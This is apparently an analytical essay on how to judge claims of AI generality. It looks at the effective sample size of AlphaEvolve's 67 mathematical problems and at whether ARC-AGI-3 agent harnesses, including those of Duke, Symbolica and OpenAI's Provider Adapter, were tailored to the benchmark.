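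Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. The total of 67 problems doesn't show this difference.

### Why 67 problems are fewer than 67 trials

The paper groups the collection's 67 problems under 44 headings, and problems under the same heading often share a scoring method, a prompt and a type of solution. If the loop succeeds on one, it is more likely to succeed on the others, so the 67 results are not independent the way 67 coin tosses are.

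The results show this clustering. Five problems concern the overlaps of functions with shifted copies, and AlphaEvolve improved four of them. It also improved both problems about spreading points so that no three form a small triangle. But it improved none of the five classical inequalities, whose answers were known, and found no counterexample to any of the first four conjectures in the group around Sendov's.

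A standard calculation from survey statistics shows how much clustering could matter. Suppose that all problems under a heading always succeed or fail together. If heading h contains m_h problems and the total is n, the collection gives as much information about the average success rate as

n² / Σ m_h²

independent trials. Three of the 44 headings have five problems each, three have three, five have two, and the other 33 have one. The sum of the squares is therefore 75 + 27 + 20 + 33 = 155, and 67² / 155 is about 29.

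The number of different problems is lower than 44 because large families have more influence on the average. One family of five that happens to suit the loop raises the total by as much as five unrelated successes. But problems under the same heading don't always share an outcome. Of the three moving sofa problems, AlphaEvolve set a new record only for the three-dimensional one. This suggests a figure between 29 and 67. The headings also overlap, since kissing numbers, spherical designs and the spacing of electrons on a sphere all involve placing points on a sphere, and this overlap lowers the figure again.

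### A test for whether two tasks are different

Headings are a rough guide because an author can divide a subject as finely as they like. The ARC Prize Foundation used a more definite test when it built the puzzle games, or environments, for its 2026 benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If so, they considered the environments likely to be too similar.

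Write L(A) and L(B) for the lengths of programs that solve environments A and B, and L(A, B) for the length of one program that solves both. The pair fails the test if

L(A, B) ≤ ½ (L(A) + L(B)).

Suppose the separate programs have 300 and 340 lines. The environments are too similar if one program of 320 lines or fewer, half their combined length of 640, can solve both. If the shortest joint program anyone can write has 450 lines, the pair passes. The idea is that when two tasks share an underlying rule, a programmer can write the rule once and use it for both.

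A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the separate programs have 300 lines each, the pair fails only if a joint program has 300 or fewer, so that solving the second environment adds no length. Near-duplicates therefore fail, but pairs that share, say, a third of their code pass. A pair can also pass when one task is just the first step of a much harder one. If the separate programs have 100 and 500 lines, the limit is 300, but a joint program still needs about 500 lines to solve the harder task. Nobody can be sure of having found the shortest joint program either, so a pair that passes might fail if someone found a shorter one.

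Even so, the test is useful for AlphaEvolve's collection. Problem 6.2 and its variant for functions that may take negative values count as two of the 67, but they look like one task, because their scoring rules differ only by an absolute value and one search program could probably serve both with a small change. By contrast, a program that finds a path for a sofa around a corner would share almost nothing with one that finds difference bases. To minimize the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between points, Georgiev and colleagues ran several dimensions and numbers of points in a single experiment, because they expected a search method that worked for one case to work for others. The collection cautiously counts all those cases as one problem.

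To apply the idea to a whole collection, a judge could divide the length of one program that solves every task by the average length of the separate programs. Three tasks with 300-line solutions and a joint program of 420 lines would count as 1.4 different tasks. Nobody has done this for the 67 problems, but a judge could start with their published programs. The judge should leave out the code of the fixed loop, which every problem shares by design.

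### Estimating the success rate on the next problem

The simplest estimate of the chance that AlphaEvolve will improve the record on another similar problem is 23/67, or about 34%. For at least matching the record, the estimate is 59/67, or about 88%. The table gives 95% ranges for both rates, using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. It holds the rates fixed and varies the number of independent trials behind them.

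| Assumption about the 67 problems | Effective trials | Chance of improving the record | Chance of matching or improving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 67 | 24–46% | 78–94% |
| Each heading counts as one trial | 44 | 22–49% | 75–95% |
| Problems under a heading always share an outcome, and large headings weigh more | 29 | 20–53% | 72–96% |

Clustering widens the ranges but doesn't change the main finding. Even with 29 effective trials, an improvement rate below about 20% would be hard to reconcile with the results. A loop tried on only one problem, and successful on it, would not give the same assurance. By the same formula, its range would run from about 21% to 100%, and people usually hear about such a result because the loop succeeded.

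The ranges account for chance but not for how the team chose the problems. They apply only to problems that these four researchers would consider worth trying and would set up with their usual skill and advice. A larger sample of the same kind would narrow the ranges but not extend them to other problems. Applying the 34% to mathematics in general would require a random sample of mathematical problems.

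Suppose that in some field, one open problem in ten asks for an object that a program can score, and the loop can do nothing with the other nine. If it improves 34% of the problems it can handle, its success rate across the field is 3.4%. An announcement that quoted only the 34% would be correct, but it would make the loop seem ten times as successful across the field as it is.

*Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, a summary of the first white paper, reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and surpassed it in 20%. The larger collection has more improvements (34%) and fewer matches (54%), but also more failures (12% instead of about 5%). The two sets overlap, so a reader should not add them together as 117 separate trials. The team had also become better at using the system between the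 two, so the change in the rates could reflect the choice of problems, the users' skill or both.

### Narrower systems before AlphaEvolve

This breadth was unusual compared with earlier systems from the same company. DeepMind built AlphaTensor (2022) to find ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, with fewer individual multiplications. It treated the search as a game whose moves and scoring applied only to matrix multiplication. AlphaTensor could handle matrices of many sizes, but it couldn't take on a problem about sofas or sets of whole numbers without being adapted.

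FunSearch (2023), AlphaEvolve's direct predecessor, already used a language model to rewrite programs that an evaluator scored. DeepMind applied it to cap sets, which are large sets of points with no three in a line, and to packing items into bins. Jordan Ellenberg and other researchers later wrote a new implementation and applied it to the problem of avoiding isosceles triangles in a grid. FunSearch was therefore reusable, but within tighter limits than AlphaEvolve. According to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce from the first white paper, FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines and needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, its evaluators can run for hours on many machines, and it needs thousands of model outputs rather than millions.

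Each of these changes lets the loop handle problems that the older one would have excluded, so the gain in breadth came partly from engineering. It also came partly from the models, since AlphaEvolve benefits from larger language models and FunSearch did not. When a loop handles more problems than its predecessor, a judge cannot attribute the whole increase to either cause.

A system that works on many problems need not do worse on one of them than a system built for that problem. AlphaEvolve, the broader system, found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires. AlphaTensor, which was built for matrix multiplication, had beaten Strassen's method for matrices of this size only in binary arithmetic.

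Conventional software can be broad too. Tao writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve often does about as well as an expert could with traditional optimisation software, and that its advantage is scale, particularly on variants of a problem. After AlphaEvolve improved the record for spreading 14 points in three-dimensional space, Timo Berthold improved it further and published the result on the blog of FICO, which sells optimisation software. Engineers have long applied such software to very different problems without changing its code, and few people would call it generally intelligent. But an expert usually has to translate each problem into equations the software accepts and choose a suitable method. AlphaEvolve's breadth is more interesting because the model writes the search method itself.

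### Later and independent reuse

New problems outside the collection are better evidence than a longer list of variants, especially when someone other than the developers chooses them. In October 2025, Ellenberg asked Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on a question about permutations, the possible orders of a deck of cards. Quanta Magazine reports that Ellenberg and four other mathematicians wanted pairs of permutations with the largest possible d-invariant, a measure of complexity. After one night, AlphaEvolve had produced a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The group then discovered that the permutations between each pair formed a high-dimensional cube, a structure nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to find.

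The loop was still maximising a score, and people recognised what was important in its output. But the problem came from a field that the 67 problems had barely covered, and the people who posed it had not built the system. It is therefore stronger evidence of generality than a sixth problem about overlapping functions would have been.

Google has also used the system well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports a 30% reduction in the errors that a DNA-sequencing tool makes when detecting genetic variants, and a 10.4% gain in a logistics company's routing efficiency. In mathematics, it reports better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can grow before it must contain certain patterns. A program can score the result in each of these cases, so they widen the range of topics more than the range of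 task types.

Other developers have built their own evolutionary loops. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported that researchers outside Google could not use AlphaEvolve when it first appeared. Asankhaya Sharma then released OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation, and ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve followed. If these loops succeed, their success cannot depend on undocumented adjustments inside Google, which is evidence that the general design is reusable. Their success doesn't add to the count for AlphaEvolve itself, which runs different code. If outsiders only repeat a well-known test, such as packing circles in a square, they show that the result is reliable but not that the loop can handle new problems.

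### Successes without the number of attempts

Google DeepMind's review presents a selection of AlphaEvolve's most significant results but does not give the number of problems that people tried. This is normal for a company announcement, but it means the list can't be used to estimate a success rate. The same list of 20 results could come from 25 attempts, in which case a new user could expect AlphaEvolve to work, or from 2,000 attempts, in which case the user should expect it to fail.

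The problem goes beyond one company. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models are having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in mathematics. Geordie Williamson, one of the five mathematicians in the permutation project, said he can now do in 20 minutes an experiment that would have taken him two weeks, and that most of the time it doesn't work. When attempts take less effort, each success can come with more unreported failures, because people have less reason to choose their problems carefully or to write up what went wrong. A reusable loop reduces the effort per attempt, so complete reporting matters more than it did for bespoke systems, where each attempt took months and a failure was harder to forget.

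A judge should ask for the full list of problems, preferably one fixed before the first run, and for the effort spent on each. Without a limit on effort, a team can keep working on promising problems and abandon the others early, which raises the number of successes in a way that later users can't expect to repeat.

Suppose someone fixes a list of 50 open problems in advance, gives a system the same budget for each, and reports that it solved 2. The success rate is 4%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 13%. Google DeepMind's review, by comparison, credits AlphaEvolve with having "helped solve Erdős problems" but doesn't give the number of solutions or attempts.

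The invented system would not be weaker than AlphaEvolve just because its success rate was 4% rather than 34%. Solving an open problem is usually much harder than slightly improving a known bound, and AlphaEvolve's users chose problems to suit their tool. But knowing about all 50 attempts, and not only the two solved problems, would let a reader estimate how the system would do on a 51st problem of the same kind.

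## Checking whether a harness was tailored to its test

Tailoring means designing a harness with knowledge of the tasks that will be used to score it. A loop may succeed on many problems because its designers knew those problems when they built it. AlphaEvolve's users put their advice in each problem's prompt, where outsiders can often read it. Designers can instead build their knowledge into the harness itself, where it looks like part of the fixed loop and an inventory of per-problem inputs can miss it. The judge therefore also has to ask what the designers knew about the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a useful case because its makers wrote rules against tailoring and then had to apply them.

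### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games built by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and responds with a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas introduced in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level at their first attempt.

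The score measures how economically a system plays compared with people. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, the system earns

(h/a)²

for that level. The foundation caps h/a at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. If people need 20 actions and the system needs 40, it earns 25%. In official runs, the foundation stops the system at five times the human count, when it could earn only about 4%. Later levels carry more weight. A system that plays the first three levels of a five-level game at human pace and then gets stuck earns 40% for the game.

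Only actions inside the game count against a system's score, so it can reason, run code or search its notes between moves without penalty. A harness can therefore help a great deal, for example by letting the model write a small simulation of the game and test its plans there.

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their makers' servers. It reserves the other 55 for its prize competition.

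### Two kinds of overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways preparation can inflate a score. One is task-specific overfitting, where someone builds or trains a system with knowledge of particular games and then tests it on the same games. The foundation released its own extreme example, a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made, but would be useless on any other game.

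Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone prepares a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train a model on thousands of similar artificial games, or write strategies for such games into a prompt. Such a system could do well on ARC-AGI-3 games that nobody had seen before and still be no better at anything else. Under the foundation's strict definition, even the choice of tools can count if the designer made it with the benchmark in mind.

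This was why the foundation originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers 2m to any AI that matches untrained humans*, François Chollet defends this rule by arguing that a general intelligence should be able to solve any new task independently, as ordinary people do with these games. One objection is that a model can't use tools without a harness, and the paper never defines which harnesses would be acceptable. The rule also treats the same tool differently depending on who runs it. A model's maker may run code behind its own interface, where the foundation can't see it, but the rule disqualifies an outside researcher who gives the model a Python interpreter.

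### What the 97.1% result supports

The foundation's main evidence against tailored harnesses comes from an experiment it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses and gave them three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which included games the researchers hadn't seen. In the harness from a team at Duke University, the model writes Python code to search the record of its past moves, so it doesn't have to reread every frame. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

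The two results show that the harness helped enormously on one unfamiliar game and not at all on another. This is a weaker finding than the one in *ARC-AGI-3*, which presents the results as clear evidence that gains on games the designers have seen do not carry over to unseen ones. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the Duke team had, so if the team had no other access to TR87, the 97.1% was itself a success on a held-out game.

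The team's overall score also suggests that much of the gain carried over to the other games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Duke harness at 50.2% on the public games, in an entry dated 13 March 2026, shortly before the launch. Even if the harness had scored 100% on all three of its development games, it would have needed an average of about 43% on the other 22 to reach that score. The score is self-reported, and the calculation assumes that the team had not revised the harness after seeing more games. With those caveats, the score is good evidence against severe task-specific overfitting. It does not test for domain-specific overfitting, because all 25 games belong to the same benchmark.

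### The dispute over Agentica

The same distinction helps settle an argument that began the day the benchmark launched. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games in a harness built with Agentica, the company's software kit for making agents. The system passed 113 of 182 levels and completed 7 of the 25 games, at a cost of $1,005. Symbolica described the score as unverified and compared it with 0.2% for Opus 4.6 on its own. The 0.2% figure resembles those on the foundation's leaderboard, which come only from hidden games. If Symbolica took it from there, the headline compared results on two different sets of games.

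In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv noted that the harness did not qualify for the official leaderboard but that, according to its developers, it was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts, which Symbolica had published. A participant who had worked on early versions of Agentica answered that Agentica itself was not made for any one application, but that the interface and instructions connecting it to an application always are. The participant said Symbolica had tried to give the model a simple, efficient way to play the games without telling it any solutions.

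Readers of the prompts agreed that Symbolica had written them for ARC-AGI-3, but disagreed about how much they told the model about the games. One critic said they encoded "a ton of knowledge" about the tasks, and another said they explained the rules so that the model didn't have to discover them. A third reader, who had skimmed them, found general hints about playing games but nothing specific to any of the 25 games. A defender of the harness described them as the controls and some basic guidelines. The prompts also have to organise the work, because the harness uses one main agent that leaves all the playing to other agents, which report back in short summaries.

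Symbolica's own table helps show whether its harness, Agentica, was tailored to particular games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the harness had already solved the three preview games before the launch, so its designers had the most opportunity to tailor it to those. Agentica averaged about 34% on these three at launch and about 36% on the other 22. Three games are too few for a precise comparison, especially when scores ranged from 0.22% to 97.6%, but there is no sign that the harness depended on the preview games. Like the Duke harness, Agentica did well on TR87 (69.21%) and almost completely failed on BP35 (0.22%). The two harnesses have different designs but used the same model, so the games and the model probably explain much of this pattern.

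Both sides were therefore right about different things. The kit is reusable, but people had prepared the harness's other two parts, the game interface and the prompts, for this benchmark. The harness's 36% score shows that Opus 4.6 could learn many unfamiliar games once people had given it a suitable method. It is much weaker evidence that the model could have worked out that method itself, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

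### How the rules changed

The foundation later relaxed its ban. ARC Prize's later *Official Testing Policy*, which refers to results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, differs from the April 2026 paper on several points.

| | April 2026 paper | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Official model tests | One short instruction and "no harness" | A Standard harness and a Provider Adapter harness, with separately labelled results |
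| Harnesses from outsiders | Community leaderboard only, with no verification by default | Community leaderboard after a light review, with a route to the Verified Leaderboard for exceptional open-source entries |
| Difficulty of the public games | Materially easier than the hidden games | Harder than the semi-private games |

The Provider Adapter uses the model maker's own memory features and, according to ARC Prize, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. A feature that a company offers to all its customers isn't tailored to a benchmark just because it helps there. But someone who switches it on after seeing a poor score is using some knowledge of the test.

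The policy on outside harnesses changed more fundamentally. In April, the foundation excluded benchmark-specific harnesses from its official leaderboard. Under the later policy, it can select an open-source system and check whether the system scores as well on hidden games.

### What each check can miss

Hidden games are the strongest protection against task-specific overfitting, because nobody can replay the solution to a game they have never seen. ARC Prize deliberately made its hidden games different from the public ones. The protection isn't perfect, since testing a commercial model means sending the semi-private games to its maker's servers. ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep the data but acknowledges that some may leak over time.

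Keeping a game completely secret does little to prevent domain-specific overfitting. In a 2025 preview competition, the foundation scored entries on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% using a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture on the screen, so that it could explore efficiently. It was clearly specialized for games of this type, and this helped it score well on the hidden games.

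Hidden games can also help show that a design is reusable. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs led the 2026 competition at its first milestone, using a small open-source model. The model plays by writing and running Python code, similar to the Duke harness. The competition keeps its evaluation games secret, so this is evidence that the approach works with another model and beyond the public games, though only within ARC-AGI-3.

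The next check compares public and hidden scores. When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts the result only if the two scores differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. A harness that replays stored solutions would fail, because it would get 100% on the public games and almost nothing on the hidden ones. A harness with good general advice for ARC-AGI-3 games could raise both scores equally and pass. The check is almost useless for very low scores, because a system that scores 14% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 0% on the hidden ones would also pass.

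What the gap means depends on which set is harder, and the paper and the policy conflict on this. As an invented example, suppose an untailored system would score 10 points higher on the semi-private games, which the policy suggests are easier. A harness that scores 60% on the public games should then score 70% on the semi-private ones. If it scores 50%, it falls 20 points short but still passes, because the visible gap is only 10 points. If the public games are easier, as the paper says, the same 10-point drop might reflect only the difference in difficulty. Results from untailored systems on both sets are needed to tell which reading is right.

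An entry's presence on ARC Prize's community leaderboard doesn't prove that its harness is general. ARC Prize requires entries to be general-purpose and reproducible, but reserves the right to decide what qualifies. A harness that plays all 25 games with the same code is general-purpose in one sense, but it can still be useless outside the benchmark. By the end of July 2026, three ARC-AGI-3 entries had reported scores of at least 99%, all on the public games and none verified. The leaderboard also includes ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", at 95.3%, which ARC Prize describes as having the maximum human intelligence built in.

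ARC Prize lists a commercial model on its Verified Leaderboard only if the company's model service earns more than $10 million a month. Its reasoning is that a company with many paying customers has to make a model that works on their varied tasks, so it has less freedom to specialise in one benchmark. This is a reasonable but incomplete safeguard, because a large company can serve its customers and also train on puzzles that resemble the benchmark's. It may also have more to gain than a small company from a high score on a famous benchmark. The threshold also excludes small companies, however general their models are.

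The foundation has found signs of benchmark knowledge in a model from a company that easily meets this threshold. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles represent colours as numbers, the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though the prompt had not mentioned the colours or named the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, whether by accident or design. Inspecting the harness would not have revealed this, because the knowledge was in the model.

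For outside submissions, ARC Prize also reviews the code, mainly to confirm that it follows the rules, doesn't record sensitive data and doesn't contact unknown services. Requiring entrants to publish the full solution may do more to expose tailoring, because anyone can then read the prompts, as people did with Symbolica's.

### Pokémon with and without navigation aids

Pokémon games are another common test for AI agents, and they show a limit of judging tailoring by the harness alone. Finishing one takes many hours of exploring a large world, winning battles and solving puzzles. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* using a harness made by the developer Joel Zhang. The harness gave the model map information from the game's memory as text and included a helper for finding routes. These aids removed a large part of the difficulty, because a model can easily get lost when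 navigating from pictures alone.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* cites Anthropic's report that its model Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* with a "minimal, vision-only harness", which supplied screenshots. This harness gave much less help with navigation than Zhang's, so the result is better evidence that the model could find its own way. Because the two runs used different models and different versions of the game, comparing them doesn't show how much Zhang's aids contributed. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same game with and without the aids.

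A model can already know a game that it plays only from screenshots. Players have written detailed guides to Pokémon for decades, and a model may have learned the route from them in training. Fable 5 did not complete every game in ARC-AGI-3, which is built to avoid that kind of prior knowledge. A sparse harness removes any help its designer might have given, but the judge still has to consider what the model already knew about the task.

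Running a harness on a second test gives some further evidence of whether it was tailored to the first. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that began *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald* without hand-made tools and later played ARC-AGI-3, building its own collection of skills as it went. Its public ARC-AGI-3 score of 20.5% is far below the best on the community leaderboard. But people had less opportunity to build knowledge of either test into it, so a given score would be better evidence of the system's own ability to adapt.

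### Signs a reader can look for

The prompts are the easiest place to start. For each instruction, a reader can ask whether it would still make sense if the harness had to repair software or book a flight. "Check your work before you finish" would, but "Click each coloured block once to see what moves" would not. The second instruction also supplies some of the exploration that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. It could help on every hidden game, so a good score on those games wouldn't rule out tailoring. In its official instruction in April, the foundation told the model only that it was playing a game, that it should win, and how its replies would work.

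A harness's tools can be checked in a similar way. A command line, a text search and a Python interpreter are useful for almost any task on a computer, while a function that lists the movable objects in a 64 × 64 grid, or reads a Pokémon map from memory, is useful for far fewer. General tools aren't enough to produce a high score. When the foundation adapted an existing agent harness called OpenClaw to ARC-AGI-3 and gave it memory and code tools, it scored 5.2% on the public games, against 50.2% for the Duke harness. The difference may come from the models, the prompts or how each harness presents the game, so it doesn't measure tailoring.

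In the code, the clearest warning signs are the names of individual games, special rules that apply only to them, and stored lists of moves. Saved notes can have the same effect, even if the code contains nothing about the test. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* discloses that its runs with a score of 100% on the public games were "warm", meaning that the agent reused what it had learned in previous runs. In another run, the company gave one model the knowledge that a different model had gathered. These runs show that an agent can accumulate useful notes, but they aren't first encounters with the games. A reader should check whether the agent started with an empty memory and without "skills" extracted from earlier logs. One community entry used software to extract such skills.

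Announcements often describe a general system that its makers adapted to a benchmark. For example, NVIDIA first demonstrated its coding agent AVO on software engineering and on tuning programs for graphics chips, then adapted it to ARC-AGI-3. The earlier work is evidence that the core is reusable, but the adaptation may have been a few lines connecting the agent to the game, or it may have included a detailed strategy. Strands Agents goes further and says it reached 99.95% with the same minimal harness developers ship in their products. In both cases, the most useful check is to compare the version customers use with the version that played the games. If the only additions are a way to receive frames and send actions, the claim of generality is much stronger.

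The dates of changes to the prompts also help. If the designers last changed the prompts before they had access to the games, they can't have tailored the prompts to particular games, though they may have known the format. If they made dozens of changes after seeing scores, some probably reflect what went wrong on particular games, even if the wording looks general.

Choosing the best of several versions may leave no trace in the final harness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team tries 20 equally good versions, each with a true average of 30%, and that luck typically moves a score by about 5 points either way. The best of the 20 will score about 39% on average. If the team publishes only that version, a reader will find nothing suspicious in its prompts, tools or code, but its score will be about 9 points too high. The reader needs to know how many versions the team tried and how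 the chosen one did on games that weren't used to choose it.

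## Comparing one model under different human-built harnesses

Reading a harness's prompts and code can reveal what its designers knew about a test, but not how much of the score depends on the harness. A judge can measure this dependence by running the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses. The result depends heavily on the choice of the second harness, because almost any extra help looks impressive next to a bare interface, while a good general-purpose harness may do as well as an elaborate specialised one.

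### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize tested six reasoning settings, which control how much private reasoning the model does before it replies.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Adapter's lead (points) |
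|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, so it is cleaner to compare the harnesses within each row, where the setting is the same. Changing the reasoning setting changed Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the adapter. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, Astra with reasoning off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

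ARC Prize describes two features of the adapter. The first is retained reasoning. Suppose Astra presses a key, sees a blue block move, and works out privately that blue blocks slide until they hit a wall. If it doesn't write this in its notes, the Standard harness drops the deduction, and Astra may have to make it again on the next move. With retained reasoning, the deduction stays in the conversation and Astra can use it, though ARC Prize can't read it because OpenAI keeps this reasoning hidden.

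The second feature, compaction, replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long, and the model continues from there. Without compaction, the harness that OpenAI examined in July could hold only about 42 frames within its 175,000-character limit, because each frame took 4,096 characters, one for each cell in the grid. By the 100th move of a game, a model would have lost access to more than half of what it had seen.

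These explanations don't fully account for the table. With reasoning off, Astra should have had little private reasoning to retain, yet it scored 96.7% in the adapter. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter stores the conversation, may matter more at that setting. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning off than at the "low" setting. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its working in visible notes, which this harness keeps. Both ideas are guesses, because ARC Prize gives one score per setting and no separate results for the two features.

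ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra did this fairly well. It invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. The Standard harness is the same for every model, but it puts models at a disadvantage to the people who set the human baseline, who could remember their thoughts from one move to the next without writing them down.

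### OpenAI's test with an earlier model

OpenAI had already tried similar settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose poor score led the company to examine the harness. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

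The experiment changed several things at once. OpenAI rebuilt the harness around its own programming interface and turned on both features. It also changed the conversation limit from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads. The company considers this last change minor because its models read the game grids at about one token per character. It describes an improvement after each feature but gives only the combined score. Separating their effects would take four runs on the same games: one with neither feature, one with each alone, and one with both.

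OpenAI doesn't report repeated runs either. ARC Prize's later results make the main finding more credible, because an independent tester again saw a large gain, this time on hidden games.

Many readers saw these results as a single comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% on the hidden games. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this comparison without explaining that only Astra had the adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement between models.

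Even with the right figures, the judge can't divide the whole rise neatly between the model and the harness. Write S(m, h) for the score of model m in harness h. The effect of changing from harness h₁ to h₂ is

S(m, h₂) − S(m, h₁),

which can be different for each model. As an illustration, suppose Sol would score 38.3% on the hidden games with the adapter, as it did on the public games in OpenAI's test. The total rise from Sol in the Standard harness to Astra in the adapter is 92.1 points. If the judge changes the harness first, the harness accounts for 30.5 points and the model for 61.6. If the judge changes the model first, the harness accounts for 37.2 and the model for 54.9. Both calculations are correct, so it is better to report all four scores than to credit one percentage to the harness.

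### General-purpose tools on ARC-AGI-3

Memory features are only one kind of general help a harness can give. The OpenClaw run also gave the model code tools. It scored 5.2% on the public games, and ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists its cost as $2,912. Karten notes that the run used a Claude model and that the best verified model had reached only 1.5% by the end of June. The two scores come from different sets of games and perhaps different models, so we can't tell from them how much OpenClaw helped.

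Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, reported a far better result with a newer model. It said Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% and completed every level in its harness, compared with the model's verified score of 30.16%. The post mentions 25 games, which matches the size of the public set, while the verified score comes from the hidden games in ARC Prize's harness. The two scores therefore differ in harness, games and tester. The choice of games alone probably doesn't explain the 70-point gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two sets differed by only about 5 points in the official harness. But developers can study the public games, and nobody outside the company has verified the 99.95%.

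The published code only partly supports the company's description of this harness as the minimal one that its customers use. The loop and the basic tools for searching and editing files are general, but a separate runner is specific to ARC-AGI-3. It turns each grid into text, saves the current board, keeps a log of the whole game, and prompts the model for a list of moves. If the model omits the list, the runner sends a reminder that uses the benchmark's action names. ARC Prize's harness instead requires one action per reply, as ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent* explains.

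Much of this design comes from PRO-LONG, a research harness built by a team that helped ARC Prize with early testing of the benchmark. The runner creates a new agent each time it needs more moves, so the agent's memory is in the log and its other files. This solves the memory problem differently from OpenAI's approach and doesn't depend on one company's hidden reasoning.

Strands Agents has an interest in a high score because the post advertises its kit, but it published the code, so others can repeat the test. NVIDIA also reported that Opus 5 completed every level in NVIDIA's own harness. If two teams can get almost perfect scores from the same model with different harnesses, the scores are less likely to come from a trick peculiar to one harness. Both teams could still have prepared for this type of game.

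### When a reusable harness does much of the work

The Provider Adapter is reusable across tasks, which is the kind of reuse that matters most for generality. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and its coding agent, and any developer can turn them on for other tasks. The adapter is much less reusable across models, because one company's model can't use the hidden reasoning that another company's service has stored. The adapter also raised Astra's score by at least 36 points at every reasoning setting, so a harness that works on many tasks can still account for much of a result.

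Whether this should reduce the weight of the result depends on the claim. The 99.9% is the right figure for claiming that developers who use Astra with these features can expect it to learn unfamiliar puzzle games, since they will have the same features. Claiming that Astra learns such games better than a rival requires comparing the adapter's score with the rival's score when the rival uses its own maker's memory features. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. This is a good reason to be careful when ranking models, but a weaker objection to using the score to predict customers' results, because customers can assemble the same system.

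A neutral harness can still disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. A harness that removes that reasoning therefore tests these models under conditions they weren't trained for, while a model trained to keep visible notes might lose less. The Standard harness gives models the same interface, but their scores may partly reflect how well that interface matches their training.

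### General against task-specific harnesses

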